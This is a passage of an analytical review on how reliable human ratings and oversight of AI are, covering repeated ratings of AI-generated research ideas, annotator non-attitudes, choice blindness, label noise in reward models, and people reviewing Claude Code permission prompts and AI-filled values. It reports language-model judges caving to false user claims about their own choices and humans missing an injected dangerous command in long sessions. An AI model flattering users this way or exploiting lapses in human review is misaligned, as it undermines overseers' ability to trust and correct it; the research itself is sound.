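Researchers invited active scientists from six departments at Duke University to complete two surveys, each presenting seven ideas. An AI system had generated six of the ideas from the published work of the scientist or her adviser. The seventh, the control idea, came from somebody else's recent paper on a related topic, which a language model had summarised in the same format. Each scientist gave every idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and graded it on eight criteria, including originality, clarity and feasibility. The control idea was the same in both surveys, and the scientists did not know that an idea would be repeated. Of the 95 scientists who answered the first survey, 63 also answered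 the second, rating the control idea again after a median of 23 days.

The team measured test–retest reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences. The ICC was 0.586, so about 59% of the variation came from some scientists being more generous than others or having better control ideas. The other 41% came from random or systematic changes between the two surveys.

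The typical error in a single score was about 1.6 points. An individual scientist's score therefore has to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 to give 95% confidence that the change is more than ordinary variation. Chance-corrected agreement between the two surveys on the eight criteria ranged from 0.29 for clarity to 0.63 for social and legal acceptability.

People are more consistent on some other tasks. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators answered five questions twice and gave the same answer 82% of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.69. Judging an early research idea is harder because the scientist has to imagine work nobody has done yet.

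### Did the scientists become more generous?

The average score for the control idea rose by 0.44 points (P = 0.121). If the scientists' standards had not changed, a shift at least this large in either direction would occur by chance in about one study in eight. The 95% interval calculated from the reported figures runs from roughly −0.1 to 1.0, so the data are compatible with no drift or with an upward drift of a full point.

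An earlier version of the paper reported a clearer result. After removing three of 60 people because their scores for the control idea had changed so much, the team found a rise of 0.61 points with P = 0.005. The revised analysis keeps all 63 people and shows what happens under various rules for removing outliers:

| People removed | Reliability (ICC) | Mean shift | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.586 | +0.44 | 0.121 |
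| 1 | 0.671 | +0.31 | 0.226 |
| 3 | 0.718 | +0.48 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.738 | +0.41 | 0.064 |

Removing a single person cuts the average shift from 0.44 to 0.31, so that person's score must have risen by eight or nine points. Removing two more people, whose scores fell by about five points each, makes the shift significant. Because the result depends on two or three people, it is weak evidence that scientists in general became more generous.

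Reliability rises with every removal because the rules exclude the people who contradicted themselves most. Someone who changes her score by eight points may have misread the scale, but she may also be showing the inconsistency the study was meant to measure. Keeping everyone is therefore the safer choice for estimating reliability.

The shift is positive under all the rules, so a small upward drift remains plausible. But if standards rose steadily, people who waited longer between surveys should have changed more, and the team found no significant sign of this. The order of the ideas, the quality of the ideas before the control and the time of day did not significantly predict the scores either.

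### Subtracting the drift

After the first survey, Zhang and colleagues used the scientists' ratings to adjust how the AI system scored ideas. The adjusted system then rescored its pool of 100 candidate ideas for each scientist and chose six for the second survey. On average, the scientists rated these six ideas 0.29 points higher than the six in the first survey. Without a control idea, a developer would probably have reported this as an improvement.

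The control idea had not changed, so any rise in its score must have come from somewhere else. The team therefore subtracted each person's change on the control idea from her change on the AI ideas:

corrected gain = (AI ideas in survey 2 − AI ideas in survey 1) − (control in survey 2 − control in survey 1)

For example, a scientist might give the AI ideas an average score of 5 the first time and 6 the second time, while her score for the control idea rises from 6 to 7. She has scored both one point more generously, so the corrected gain is zero.

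Across all 63 scientists, the correction changes the apparent gain from 0.29 to −0.16. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning a system to one set of ratings gives improvements that don't last. But the 95% interval for the corrected gain runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes both zero and the original 0.29, so the study doesn't establish whether the new ideas were better.

The interval is wide mainly because each scientist had only one control idea. Averaging over six AI ideas reduces some of the noise, but the correction depends on the difference between two single scores, one from each survey. Those differences have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points across the 63 scientists, which gives the average correction a standard error of 0.28. The standard error of the corrected gain is only slightly larger, about 0.31.

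The correction therefore removes a possible bias but adds noise. If the noise in the control scores is independent of everything else, subtracting the control makes the estimate more accurate on average only when the true drift is larger than about 0.28 points. The best estimate of the drift is 0.44 points, but it is too uncertain to show whether the correction helped. Using four control ideas per person would halve the noise if their errors were independent, but it would also make the surveys longer and people more likely to recognise a repeated idea.

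Recognition could also bias the correction. Scientists may rate an idea higher the second time because it is familiar and easier to follow, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude this. If the AI ideas in the second survey were new to the scientists, they would not have had this benefit, and subtracting the control's rise would understate the true gain. A safer design would also repeat a few of the first survey's AI ideas and show some scientists a control idea for the first time in the second survey.

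The adjusted system was unlikely to choose much better ideas even if the scientists' standards never changed, because it predicted their ratings poorly. In the earlier version of the paper, its scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with the ratings in the first survey, up from 0.19 before the adjustment. The correlation was weaker in the second survey, which the team attributes to changing standards. However, the system had learned from the first survey's ratings, so its predictions would fit those better anyway. The second survey also contained only ideas the system had scored highly, and correlations usually fall when all the items have similar scores.

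### Unreliable or drifting

The evidence that individual scientists are unreliable is much stronger than the evidence that they drifted. The ICC is moderate under every rule for outliers, and the revised paper calls it "the primary, robust finding". The average shift is significant only if particular people are removed. This matters to developers because averaging over 63 scientists reduces random changes but not a shared drift.

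The kidney study suggests a similar balance, with a lot of inconsistency and a small trend over time. It has the advantage of more repeats, since each person saw six cases between six and ten times, while each scientist saw one idea twice. Two scores from one scientist aren't enough to tell whether she changed her standard or answered at random.

### Whether people's priorities changed

The two studies' findings seem to conflict on whether people's underlying priorities stay stable. Keswani and colleagues report that many people changed how much weight they gave to different facts. Zhang and colleagues report that scientists gave the criteria much the same importance in both surveys, even though their overall scores changed.

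The second finding comes from a regression that predicts an idea's overall score from its grades on the eight criteria. In the earlier version of the paper, effectiveness, clarity and originality had the largest weights. The team allowed the weights to differ between the two surveys and found no significant difference for any criterion. This would fit a simple drift in which people add a little to every score but keep the same priorities. Comparisons between ideas rated in the same survey would then still be valid.

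But these weights are averages for the whole group, and they could stay the same even if one scientist came to care more about originality while another came to care more about feasibility. The changes among the kidney participants with stable answers could easily cancel out in this way, since each participant came to rely more on whichever fact mattered most to her. The scientists' data can't show whether they did the same, because seven ideas per survey are too few to estimate eight weights for one person. There may also have been changes too small to detect with 63 people.

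The kidney study estimates weights for each person, but its estimates are more likely to show changes that are only noise. So the results may not conflict. Individual priorities may change while the group's average stays roughly the same, or priorities may be constant in both studies and the changes in the kidney models may reflect inconsistent answers.

By their own account, people's general principles seem to last longer than their particular judgements. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people reread what they had written about 22 months earlier on how an AI system should behave, and 488 of them (92%) agreed that it still represented their preferences. Seeing their old answers may have encouraged them to agree. Someone can also still want an assistant to be honest and concise but change their mind about which of two answers better fits that description.

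To detect drift in one person, researchers need that person to rate many of the same items on several dates. *HorizonBench* (2026) describes a dataset in which people rate the same 52 items in seven surveys. If the errors on different items are independent, averaging over 52 items reduces the scatter in a person's measured shift to about a seventh of that from a single control item. For ratings as noisy as the scientists', the scatter would be about 0.3 points instead of 2.2, small enough to detect a one-point drift in one person.

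## Annotators who contradict themselves or miss a swapped choice

The people who changed their answers about kidney patients and research ideas may have changed their minds, or they may have wavered because the choice was close. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the more basic possibility that many annotators have no preference about what they are judging.

The idea comes from survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. An annotator who has to score a greeting from 1 to 100 may also have no opinion and give a number anyway.

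### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotations by how much they reveal about what a person values. A non-attitude reveals nothing, while a constructed preference reveals a little, because the annotator forms it from whatever she notices at the time, which may differ next time. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the procedure, such as a confusing scale or a reply she didn't read. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across wordings, although some are still unsettled. Each example below comes from one person who rated the same reply more than once.

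| Category | Reply | Ratings | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" after "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 | Fix the procedure or screen annotators |
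| Genuine but unsettled | A reply agreeing that an insurrection's leader can't be a good person | 63, 85 | Use it for training |

The answer about Kanye could seem balanced or evasive, so its score may depend on which the annotator thinks of first. This kind of ambiguity can't explain the greeting's score.

Repeated ratings can't show whether annotators interpret a question the same way. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Both can be consistent, but averaging their scores mixes two different qualities. Detecting this requires interviews or statistical tests of whether groups of people read the same question differently.

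### How the contradictions were chosen

The examples come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people chatted with 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show it, so participants could not aim for a number they had given before.

Ghafouri and colleagues began with 136 pairs of ratings in which one person had scored similar items at least 15 points apart. They kept the 44 pairs in which both items had the same prompt, reply and model. They classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference.

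So the 57% is a share of 44 contradictions and is little help in estimating how common non-attitudes are among all annotations, as the researchers acknowledge. They do not report how many identical replies received similar scores.

The classification also depends heavily on the content. For each case, the researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such a reply, and for greetings and thanks they generally decided that nobody could. They then classed all 18 contradictions about greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes. This pattern follows largely from how they assigned the categories, though they take it as support for them. Carelessness would also explain many of these ratings. An annotator who gave 10 to a suitable greeting was classed as having no opinion, but she may not have read it, which is how the researchers explained a 47 given to a reply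 that merely repeated the prompt.

Some of the repeated ratings may not come from different times. After the first message in a PRISM conversation, the screen shows two replies from the same model, and these are sometimes identical. One person gave 100 and 50 to identical replies to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice." She probably saw both copies on one screen and put the sliders in different places, since she is unlikely to have typed that sentence in two conversations and received the same reply. That would be an inconsistency, but not a change over time. The three ratings of the greeting must come from at least two screens, because no screen shows one model's reply three times.

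Turning the two ratings of the thank-you reply into a comparison would do no harm. A reward model has to give identical texts identical scores, so it can't learn anything from a preference between them.

### What counts as inconsistent

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that people scored similar items at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 pairs (36%) in a second dataset, PluriHarms.

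They chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores. But if the differences are normally distributed, about a third will exceed one standard deviation whatever their cause. The scientists who rated a research idea twice had a typical error of 1.6 points out of 10, and errors of that size would put about half of repeated scores this far apart. The percentages could therefore reflect only ordinary noise.

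Another problem with the PRISM count is that only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical replies. Nearly all the others were different replies to the same prompt, and PRISM participants were asked to give better replies higher scores. A robustness check in the appendix uses the same similarity threshold but finds 43,933 pairs, of which 55% are at least 15 points apart. The paper does not explain why this pool is 64 times as large.

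In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for requests with similar meanings and found seven pairs. They judged three pairs to be equivalent and expected people to rate one request as worse in the other four. For example, asking which personal details a school records about its pupils should seem worse than asking how it records their grades. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the annotator had rated the request expected to be worse as clearly more harmful.

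A stricter count is more informative. On the three equivalent pairs, 47 of 281 responses (17%) differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. On the other four pairs, 31 of 392 responses (8%) went more than 15 points in the wrong direction. The total is 78 of 673 responses, or 12%. Even this figure depends on one researcher's judgment of which of the seven pairs were equivalent.

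The cause of inconsistent scores matters because asking more people averages out noise but not a shift across the whole group. One pair asked in different words how to find weaknesses in an app. About 22% of people scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the individual swings cancelled out, leaving almost equal averages of 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor pair, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7 because the wording moved the group as a whole. The annotators may also have seen a real difference between the reactor versions that the researcher missed.

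### Whether stricter annotators are more consistent

The claim that inconsistency lowers harm ratings has the largest practical consequences. Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms annotators at the median on a measure of inconsistency, and the more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. Across annotators, inconsistency and average harm rating had a correlation of −0.65. If inconsistent annotators are also more lenient, averaging everyone's ratings makes dangerous requests look safer.

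To measure inconsistency, the researchers sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person and theme they calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance of her ratings in random sets of the same size

A ratio below 1 means that an annotator rates requests on the same theme more alike than requests chosen at random. But requests on the same theme differ in how harmful they are, since Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each starting request, from benign to clearly harmful, and selected their 150 to cover that range. An annotator who gives 100 to every request that mentions self-harm gets a perfect ratio of 0, while one who rates requests for help differently from requests for methods gets a higher, supposedly worse ratio. The ratio therefore measures how far an annotator judges by topic, not whether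 she would contradict herself.

It may also favour strict annotators simply because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Dividing by each person's variance corrects for this when all their ratings are compressed equally, but a ceiling compresses ratings of serious requests more than those of mild ones.

Suppose an annotator rates the requests in each of two serious themes 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and those in a mild theme 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Her average ratio is 0.42. A second annotator rates every request 40 points higher, up to the maximum of 100. Her ratings in each serious theme are 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100, and her average ratio is 0.36. She appears more consistent only because she is stricter. The size and direction of the effect depend on the mix of themes. With one serious theme instead of two, she would appear slightly less consistent. The appendix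 contains no test for a ceiling, so part of the correlation could arise this way. Repeating the analysis on requests that few people rate near 100 would be a simple check.

The paper's introduction says that removing inconsistent annotators shifts the mean rating by 13.2 points, but that is the difference between the two halves' mean ratings. Removing one half would move the overall mean by about half as much, 6.6 points.

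The other headline finding is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of requests. In the simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per request and took a majority vote on whether the rating passed 50. Drawing only from the consistent half changed the label of 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%. Drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11 labels. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which may be the source of the published figure. The dataset deliberately contains many borderline requests, so a modest shift in strictness can flip many labels. The appendix has no figure for how many would flip if half the annotators were removed at random. Nobody knows which half is closer to the truth, so a developer who kept only the consistent half might simply get a system that refuses more.

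### Fifty people and a swapped answer

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with the alternative. In the original experiments, people chose between two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. The participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested the same kind of swap on people comparing chatbot answers.

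Wu recruited 50 people online and showed each person 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. Half of the choices led to a new page that showed only one of the two answers, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. Four of these pages per person, 200 in all, showed the answer the person had rejected.

People explicitly objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. The reasons they wrote for the other 182 give a more mixed picture:

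- For 69 swaps, the reason matched the answer the person had originally chosen.
- For 42, it matched the answer on the screen.
- For 71, it was too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it".

In one of the 42 cases, a person chose an answer that explained the name "morning star" by the planet Venus. The page then displayed the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and she praised it as specific and accurate. But the people who wrote the 69 reasons that fitted the original choice seem to have remembered what they had preferred, or to have described it without reading the page closely. Of the 39 people who never objected, nine had noticed the swap and described it in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have taken it for a technical fault.

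Language models sorted the written reasons into these groups. Wu checked the sorting by hand, and a second round of models reviewed one group, but telling a vague reason from a matching one still depends partly on judgement.

### What a missed swap shows

The experiment swapped choices after annotators had clicked, when the software in an ordinary annotation project would already have stored the original choice. Nothing in the experiment made that choice wrong, so the share of swaps that went unchallenged, 91%, is not an error rate for preference data. A person can have a good reason for choosing an answer about Columbus and still forget its wording once it has left the screen, particularly if she has no stake in the matter.

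The experiment does show that a written explanation is poor evidence that a label is right. If a program assigned annotators' clicks to the wrong answers, many of them would explain the mistaken labels without complaint. Wu mentions a scoring bug that nobody discovered until months after the release of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

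Missed swaps could also alter later judgements. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people who accepted a swapped face later preferred it, and others in which reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. Nobody has tested this with chatbot answers, but an annotator who approves a summary of her supposed preferences might be influenced in the same way.

Wu also found that participants' original choices agreed with the labels in HH-RLHF only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Wu's participants or the HH-RLHF annotators may have been careless, or the two groups may have wanted different things from an answer. Showing people the same pair again, with both answers visible, would help distinguish these explanations, but Wu leaves that to future work.

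Using language models as judges does not clearly avoid the problem. Wu had fifteen models pick the better of two answers, then calmly told them they had picked the other one. Nine of the models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, but they could reread their earlier reasoning. When the first reply contained only a letter, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. When the user insisted that the other answer was much better, the typical model agreed 91% of the time.

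### Flipping labels on purpose

In a third experiment, Wu measured how much harm wrong labels do by training reward models on the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF after reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels at random. One model had 86 million parameters and the other had two billion.

Wu tracked two measures on untouched test pairs. Accuracy is how often the model gives the preferred answer the higher score, and the reward margin is how much higher that score is on average. The margin halved when 16% of labels were flipped in the small model and 33% in the larger one. Accuracy barely changed over much of this range. In the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

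The Bradley–Terry model explains most of this gap. If p is the chance that an annotator prefers A, and software then flips a share s of the labels, the recorded chance is

s + (1 − 2s) × p

With p = 95% and s = 16%, the recorded chance is about 80%. The best-fitting difference between the two scores falls by about half, from 2.9 to 1.4, but A still scores higher, as it would for any s below 50%. Halving every score leaves their order unchanged, so a halved margin doesn't mean the model has lost half its ability to tell which answer is better.

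The damage is still larger than the fall in accuracy suggests. The small model was originally only about 17 points more accurate than chance, so losing 4.5 points removed about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. With 30% of labels flipped, its choice differed from the uncorrupted model's on one test pair in five. These purely random errors also made the model rely more on length, a superficial cue. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

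To test how this affects a chatbot's answers, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to pick the best. The uncorrupted reward model then scored the picks. More corruption led to worse picks. With half the labels flipped, the picks were no better than chance, which was inevitable because such labels contain no information. The scores the corrupted models gave their own picks kept rising as the number of answers grew, but random scores would also do this, since the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two.

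Wu's flips are added to errors already in the data. Wu estimates the existing error rate at 10–15%, because researchers and annotators agreed on about 63% of HH-RLHF pairs. If both groups erred equally often and independently, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of nearly 25%.

### Close pairs

Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively. Flipping labels on the pairs with the smallest margins almost destroyed the signal, while flipping them on the pairs with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu considers this important because people are probably least certain about close pairs and so should make more of their errors there.

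It is surprising that reversed labels had more effect on close pairs than on clear ones. When two answers are almost equally good, the label is nearly random, so reversing it should change little. A wrong label on a clear pair teaches the model something false, and training gives such unexpected labels the most influence. Wu does not explain the result. It appeared in both reward models, but it needs replication on other data before developers use it to decide which labels to check first.

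### The case for treating it all as noise

Many researchers would reply that none of this calls for a theory of non-attitudes. Annotators are noisy, developers know it, and statistics has tools for noise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the developer replaces the usual loss with

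[(1 − ε) × loss with the recorded label − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

When 20% of labels are wrong (ε = 0.2), the formula gives the recorded label a weight of 1.33 and its reverse a weight of −0.33. On average, the effects of the errors cancel exactly, leaving the loss that perfect labels would have given. However, the weighting also makes the loss vary more from sample to sample. At ε = 0.4 the weights grow to 3 and −2, so the developer needs far more data, and at ε = 0.5 the formula divides by zero.

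Large datasets also tolerate a lot of random error without any correction. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a third of 300,000 labels were wrong, and the results still followed the trend the theory predicts, though a little less closely. The theory requires more comparisons when labels are noisy. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model scored 0.80 on a standard benchmark with a quarter of its labels randomised and 0.76 with half randomised. The score fell to 0.53, near chance, only when every label was random. A systematic shift in the labels did less harm than random errors.

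*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) cites a finding that 10% more flipped labels can cut a model's win rate by 30%. It proposes a noise model in which the chance of an error depends on the pair of responses being compared. However, in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), methods designed to withstand noise did slightly worse than the baseline when there was little noise.

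A weakness of most of these tests is that the researchers add the errors themselves. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for instance, compared methods after flipping 20% or 40% of the labels. Real annotators' errors may follow a pattern, and *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) imitated one by flipping labels so that shorter answers tended to win. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped this way, a method with an explicit noise model did worse than ordinary DPO.

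### What noise can and cannot explain

Noise explains much of what Ghafouri and colleagues found, including many of the 15-point differences and the swings on the app requests, which cancelled out across people. Even a true non-attitude does little harm if the annotator chooses effectively at random, because the reward model will learn to score the two answers about equally, which is correct for two ordinary greetings.

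A noise model with separate strictness and reliability parameters for each annotator can easily represent the link between inconsistency and leniency, although the researchers consider this link the hardest finding for noise models to handle. In pairwise comparisons, a constant difference in strictness cancels out because it affects both answers equally.

If the reactor requests really had the same meaning, they are a better example of something noise can't explain. So are annotators who consistently interpret "helpful" in different ways. People without an opinion also become a problem if they habitually pick the longer answer, or the one on the left, instead of choosing at random, because the reward model then learns that length or position matters. A noise model can correct for such a habit only if the developer has included it.

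Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking for these problems by repeating 5–8% of the items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, this adds about $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to catch most people who answer at random but not to rank the rest. Someone who agrees with herself 80% of the time could easily score from 60% to 95% on 20 repeats. Repeats would also miss an effect like the one in the reactor pair, because the wording would stay the same. To detect that, they propose showing different annotators different wordings of the same item and comparing the averages. They leave open whether removing the ratings that fail such checks produces a better reward model.

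## Approving and correcting a machine's proposals over a long session

Overlooking a swap in the choice-blindness experiment left the original judgement intact, but when a person only accepts or rejects what a machine proposes, overlooking an error makes the judgement itself wrong. Much everyday work with AI takes this form. Programmers approve commands that a coding assistant proposes, and annotators check labels that a program has filled in. The same question comes up dozens of times an hour, the right answer is usually yes, and saying yes takes one click.

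### Permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user's permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of plans, which outline the work the assistant intends to do.

Many users also arrange to see fewer approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

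Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading, but the rate proves little by itself because most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, someone who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous commands will still approve 99.9% of them. Plans also give people more to disagree with than single commands do. A user may reject a plan because she would rather do the work in a different order, but she will rarely have an opinion about a command that lists the files in a folder.

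The two approval rates limit what a developer could learn, because a predictable answer carries little information. If nothing else distinguishes one prompt from the next, a verdict on a single command, which is yes 97% of the time, carries at most 0.19 bits, and a verdict on a plan, which is yes 61% of the time, carries at most 0.96 bits. One verdict on a plan could therefore carry as much information as five on single commands, even if people read both equally carefully.

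### One dangerous command

To find out how carefully people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester clicked. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when the tester had already answered 50 or more prompts.

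Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people and may not mean that attention wore out. Testers were shown only one because someone who has just caught a dangerous command will watch for the next. The comparison would still be fair if the moment each tester saw the command had been chosen at random in advance, but Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose it. Testers who click quickly may get through more prompts, which would put more hasty people in the group with 50 or more. The refusal rate would then fall with session length even if every tester was as careful at the end as at the beginning.

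A 12-point gap would rarely arise by chance, even if only 100 testers saw the command that late. The late commands were probably no harder to recognise than the early ones, because Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands and did equally well at every point in the session.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which makes their performance hard to judge. The early group refused 17% of dangerous commands. If they refused 1% of harmless ones, they could sometimes tell the difference, but if they refused 15%, they were close to guessing. Real users refuse 3% of ordinary prompts. If the testers did the same, those who had answered 50 prompts were refusing dangerous commands at nearly the same rate as harmless ones.

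The setting could have biased the results in either direction. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files in it, so a destructive command would have done them no harm. A programmer with a year's work on her computer has more reason to read each command. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

Anthropic also had a model grade the damage in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among the sessions in which people approved commands by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. So manual approval lets serious damage through in real work. The comparison is weaker evidence that people do worse than the software, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen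 it to suit the task.

The company published these findings to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in finding that people review badly. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense if people read more carefully when a lot depends on it, but the experiment with the testers could not show whether they do.

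### Checking values that an AI has filled in

Annotators who check a machine's labels often have to supply the right answer when they reject a wrong one, and the extra work may discourage them from objecting. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value, described as the AI's, for one year and emissions category, and the participant marked it correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the values themselves, which let them plant errors.

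They varied three conditions at random:

- Some participants had to type the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect, while others only had to mark it.
- The first three values were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate tenth.

The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which contained a wrong value. People missed 18% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, about 23% of values copied from the wrong year or category, and 69% of values that broke the definitions in the instructions. Averaged over the four types of error, they missed about a third.

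So the participants did reject some values, but they mostly missed errors that took some understanding to see. They also made the opposite mistake with one correct value. Only 21% of people accepted it, and recognising that it was correct required knowing about two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

Hiring more checkers would catch more of some errors but fewer of others. If three people check each value independently, the majority catches 91% of the spelling errors but only 23% of the values that break the definitions, compared with 31% for one person. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between the checkers could also be misleading, because everyone who misses an error accepts the same suggested value. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the errors people would have made by themselves.

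### Effort and first impressions

Participants who had to type the right value marked fewer values as incorrect than those who only had to mark errors. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the participants' characteristics. The extra work therefore made people less likely to mark values as incorrect, but not noticeably worse at telling correct values from incorrect ones. All annotators using the same screen would share this bias. Beck and colleagues suggest having different people find and fix the errors.

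People whose first three suggested values were wrong handled the next seven much like people whose first three were correct. They may have judged each table separately, or already held opinions about AI that three examples could not change. Some may not have noticed the early errors. The study does not mention telling people whether their answers were right, and someone who accepts three wrong values without finding out has no reason to trust the fourth any less. Beck and colleagues do cite an earlier experiment in which people relied more on a system when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Three tables are also very little experience compared with the hundreds of harmless commands that a regular user of a coding assistant has approved.

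The task took about nine minutes, too short for much fatigue. People spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the others. The software did not record the order of the tables, so the researchers could not check whether accuracy changed along with speed. They studied only judgements made with the suggestions on screen, not whether a biased system changes how people judge afterwards.

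### Sceptics and the number of errors

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those who liked AI less missed fewer errors. They also rejected more correct values, but were more accurate overall. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Participants who had not taken the survey performed like the groups more favourable to AI.

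This result may depend on the share of suggestions that were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of errors and wrongly rejects 30% of correct values, while a more trusting colleague catches 65% and wrongly rejects 20%. If four values in seven are wrong, as in the experiment, the sceptic judges 73% of values correctly and her colleague 71%. If only 5% are wrong, the sceptic's accuracy falls to 70% and her colleague's rises to 79%. The sceptic catches more errors in both cases, so a developer might prefer her where missing an error is worse than rejecting a correct value. But a developer who hired sceptics to check labels that were nearly all correct could end up with less accurate data.

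### Fading over 200 photographs

Longer records exist for a simpler task. In CIFAR-10H, a public dataset, 2,571 people each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cat, frog and ship. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) used realistic examples of decline from these sessions to test an algorithm that relies less on an expert whose performance is declining. No program suggested labels to the annotators, so the sessions show the effects of repetition without a machine's proposals.

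On average, people labelled 94.9% of the photographs correctly. Mou and colleagues compared each person's first hundred answers with their last hundred and found that 18 people's accuracy had dropped by more than ten percentage points. If everyone had kept the average accuracy, chance would have produced only one or two drops that large. Other annotators labelled the same photographs accurately, so harder photographs don't explain the drops either.

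The declines took different forms. One person was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Another's accuracy fell to about 15%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, for about 20 photographs and then recovered completely. A third improved over the first few photographs, stayed almost perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered. She was one of the 18 people whose accuracy fell overall, but her early gain is the only improvement that Mou and colleagues describe. They didn't count the people whose accuracy rose.

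None of the other 2,553 people lost more than ten points of accuracy. Smaller declines could easily be hidden among them, because chance alone makes the two halves of a session differ by about three points. Averaging everyone's accuracy at each position in the session would show whether there was a small general decline, but the researchers do not report this average.

The dataset's attention checks caught only half of the 18. Each session contained ten checks among the 200 photographs, and the pass mark was 75%. The person who dropped to 15% passed nine of the ten. With one check for every 20 photographs, a lapse of that length may include only one check.

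Large declines were therefore rare in photo sorting, whereas refusals of the dangerous command were less than a third as common late in a session as early on. The form of the answer may partly explain the difference. A photo sorter has to pick one of ten categories, so if she stops looking at the photographs, she is soon wrong most of the time. But someone who approves every permission prompt without reading it is still right nearly every time, and neither she nor her employer is likely to notice her inattention until a dangerous command appears.

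### Growing more careful

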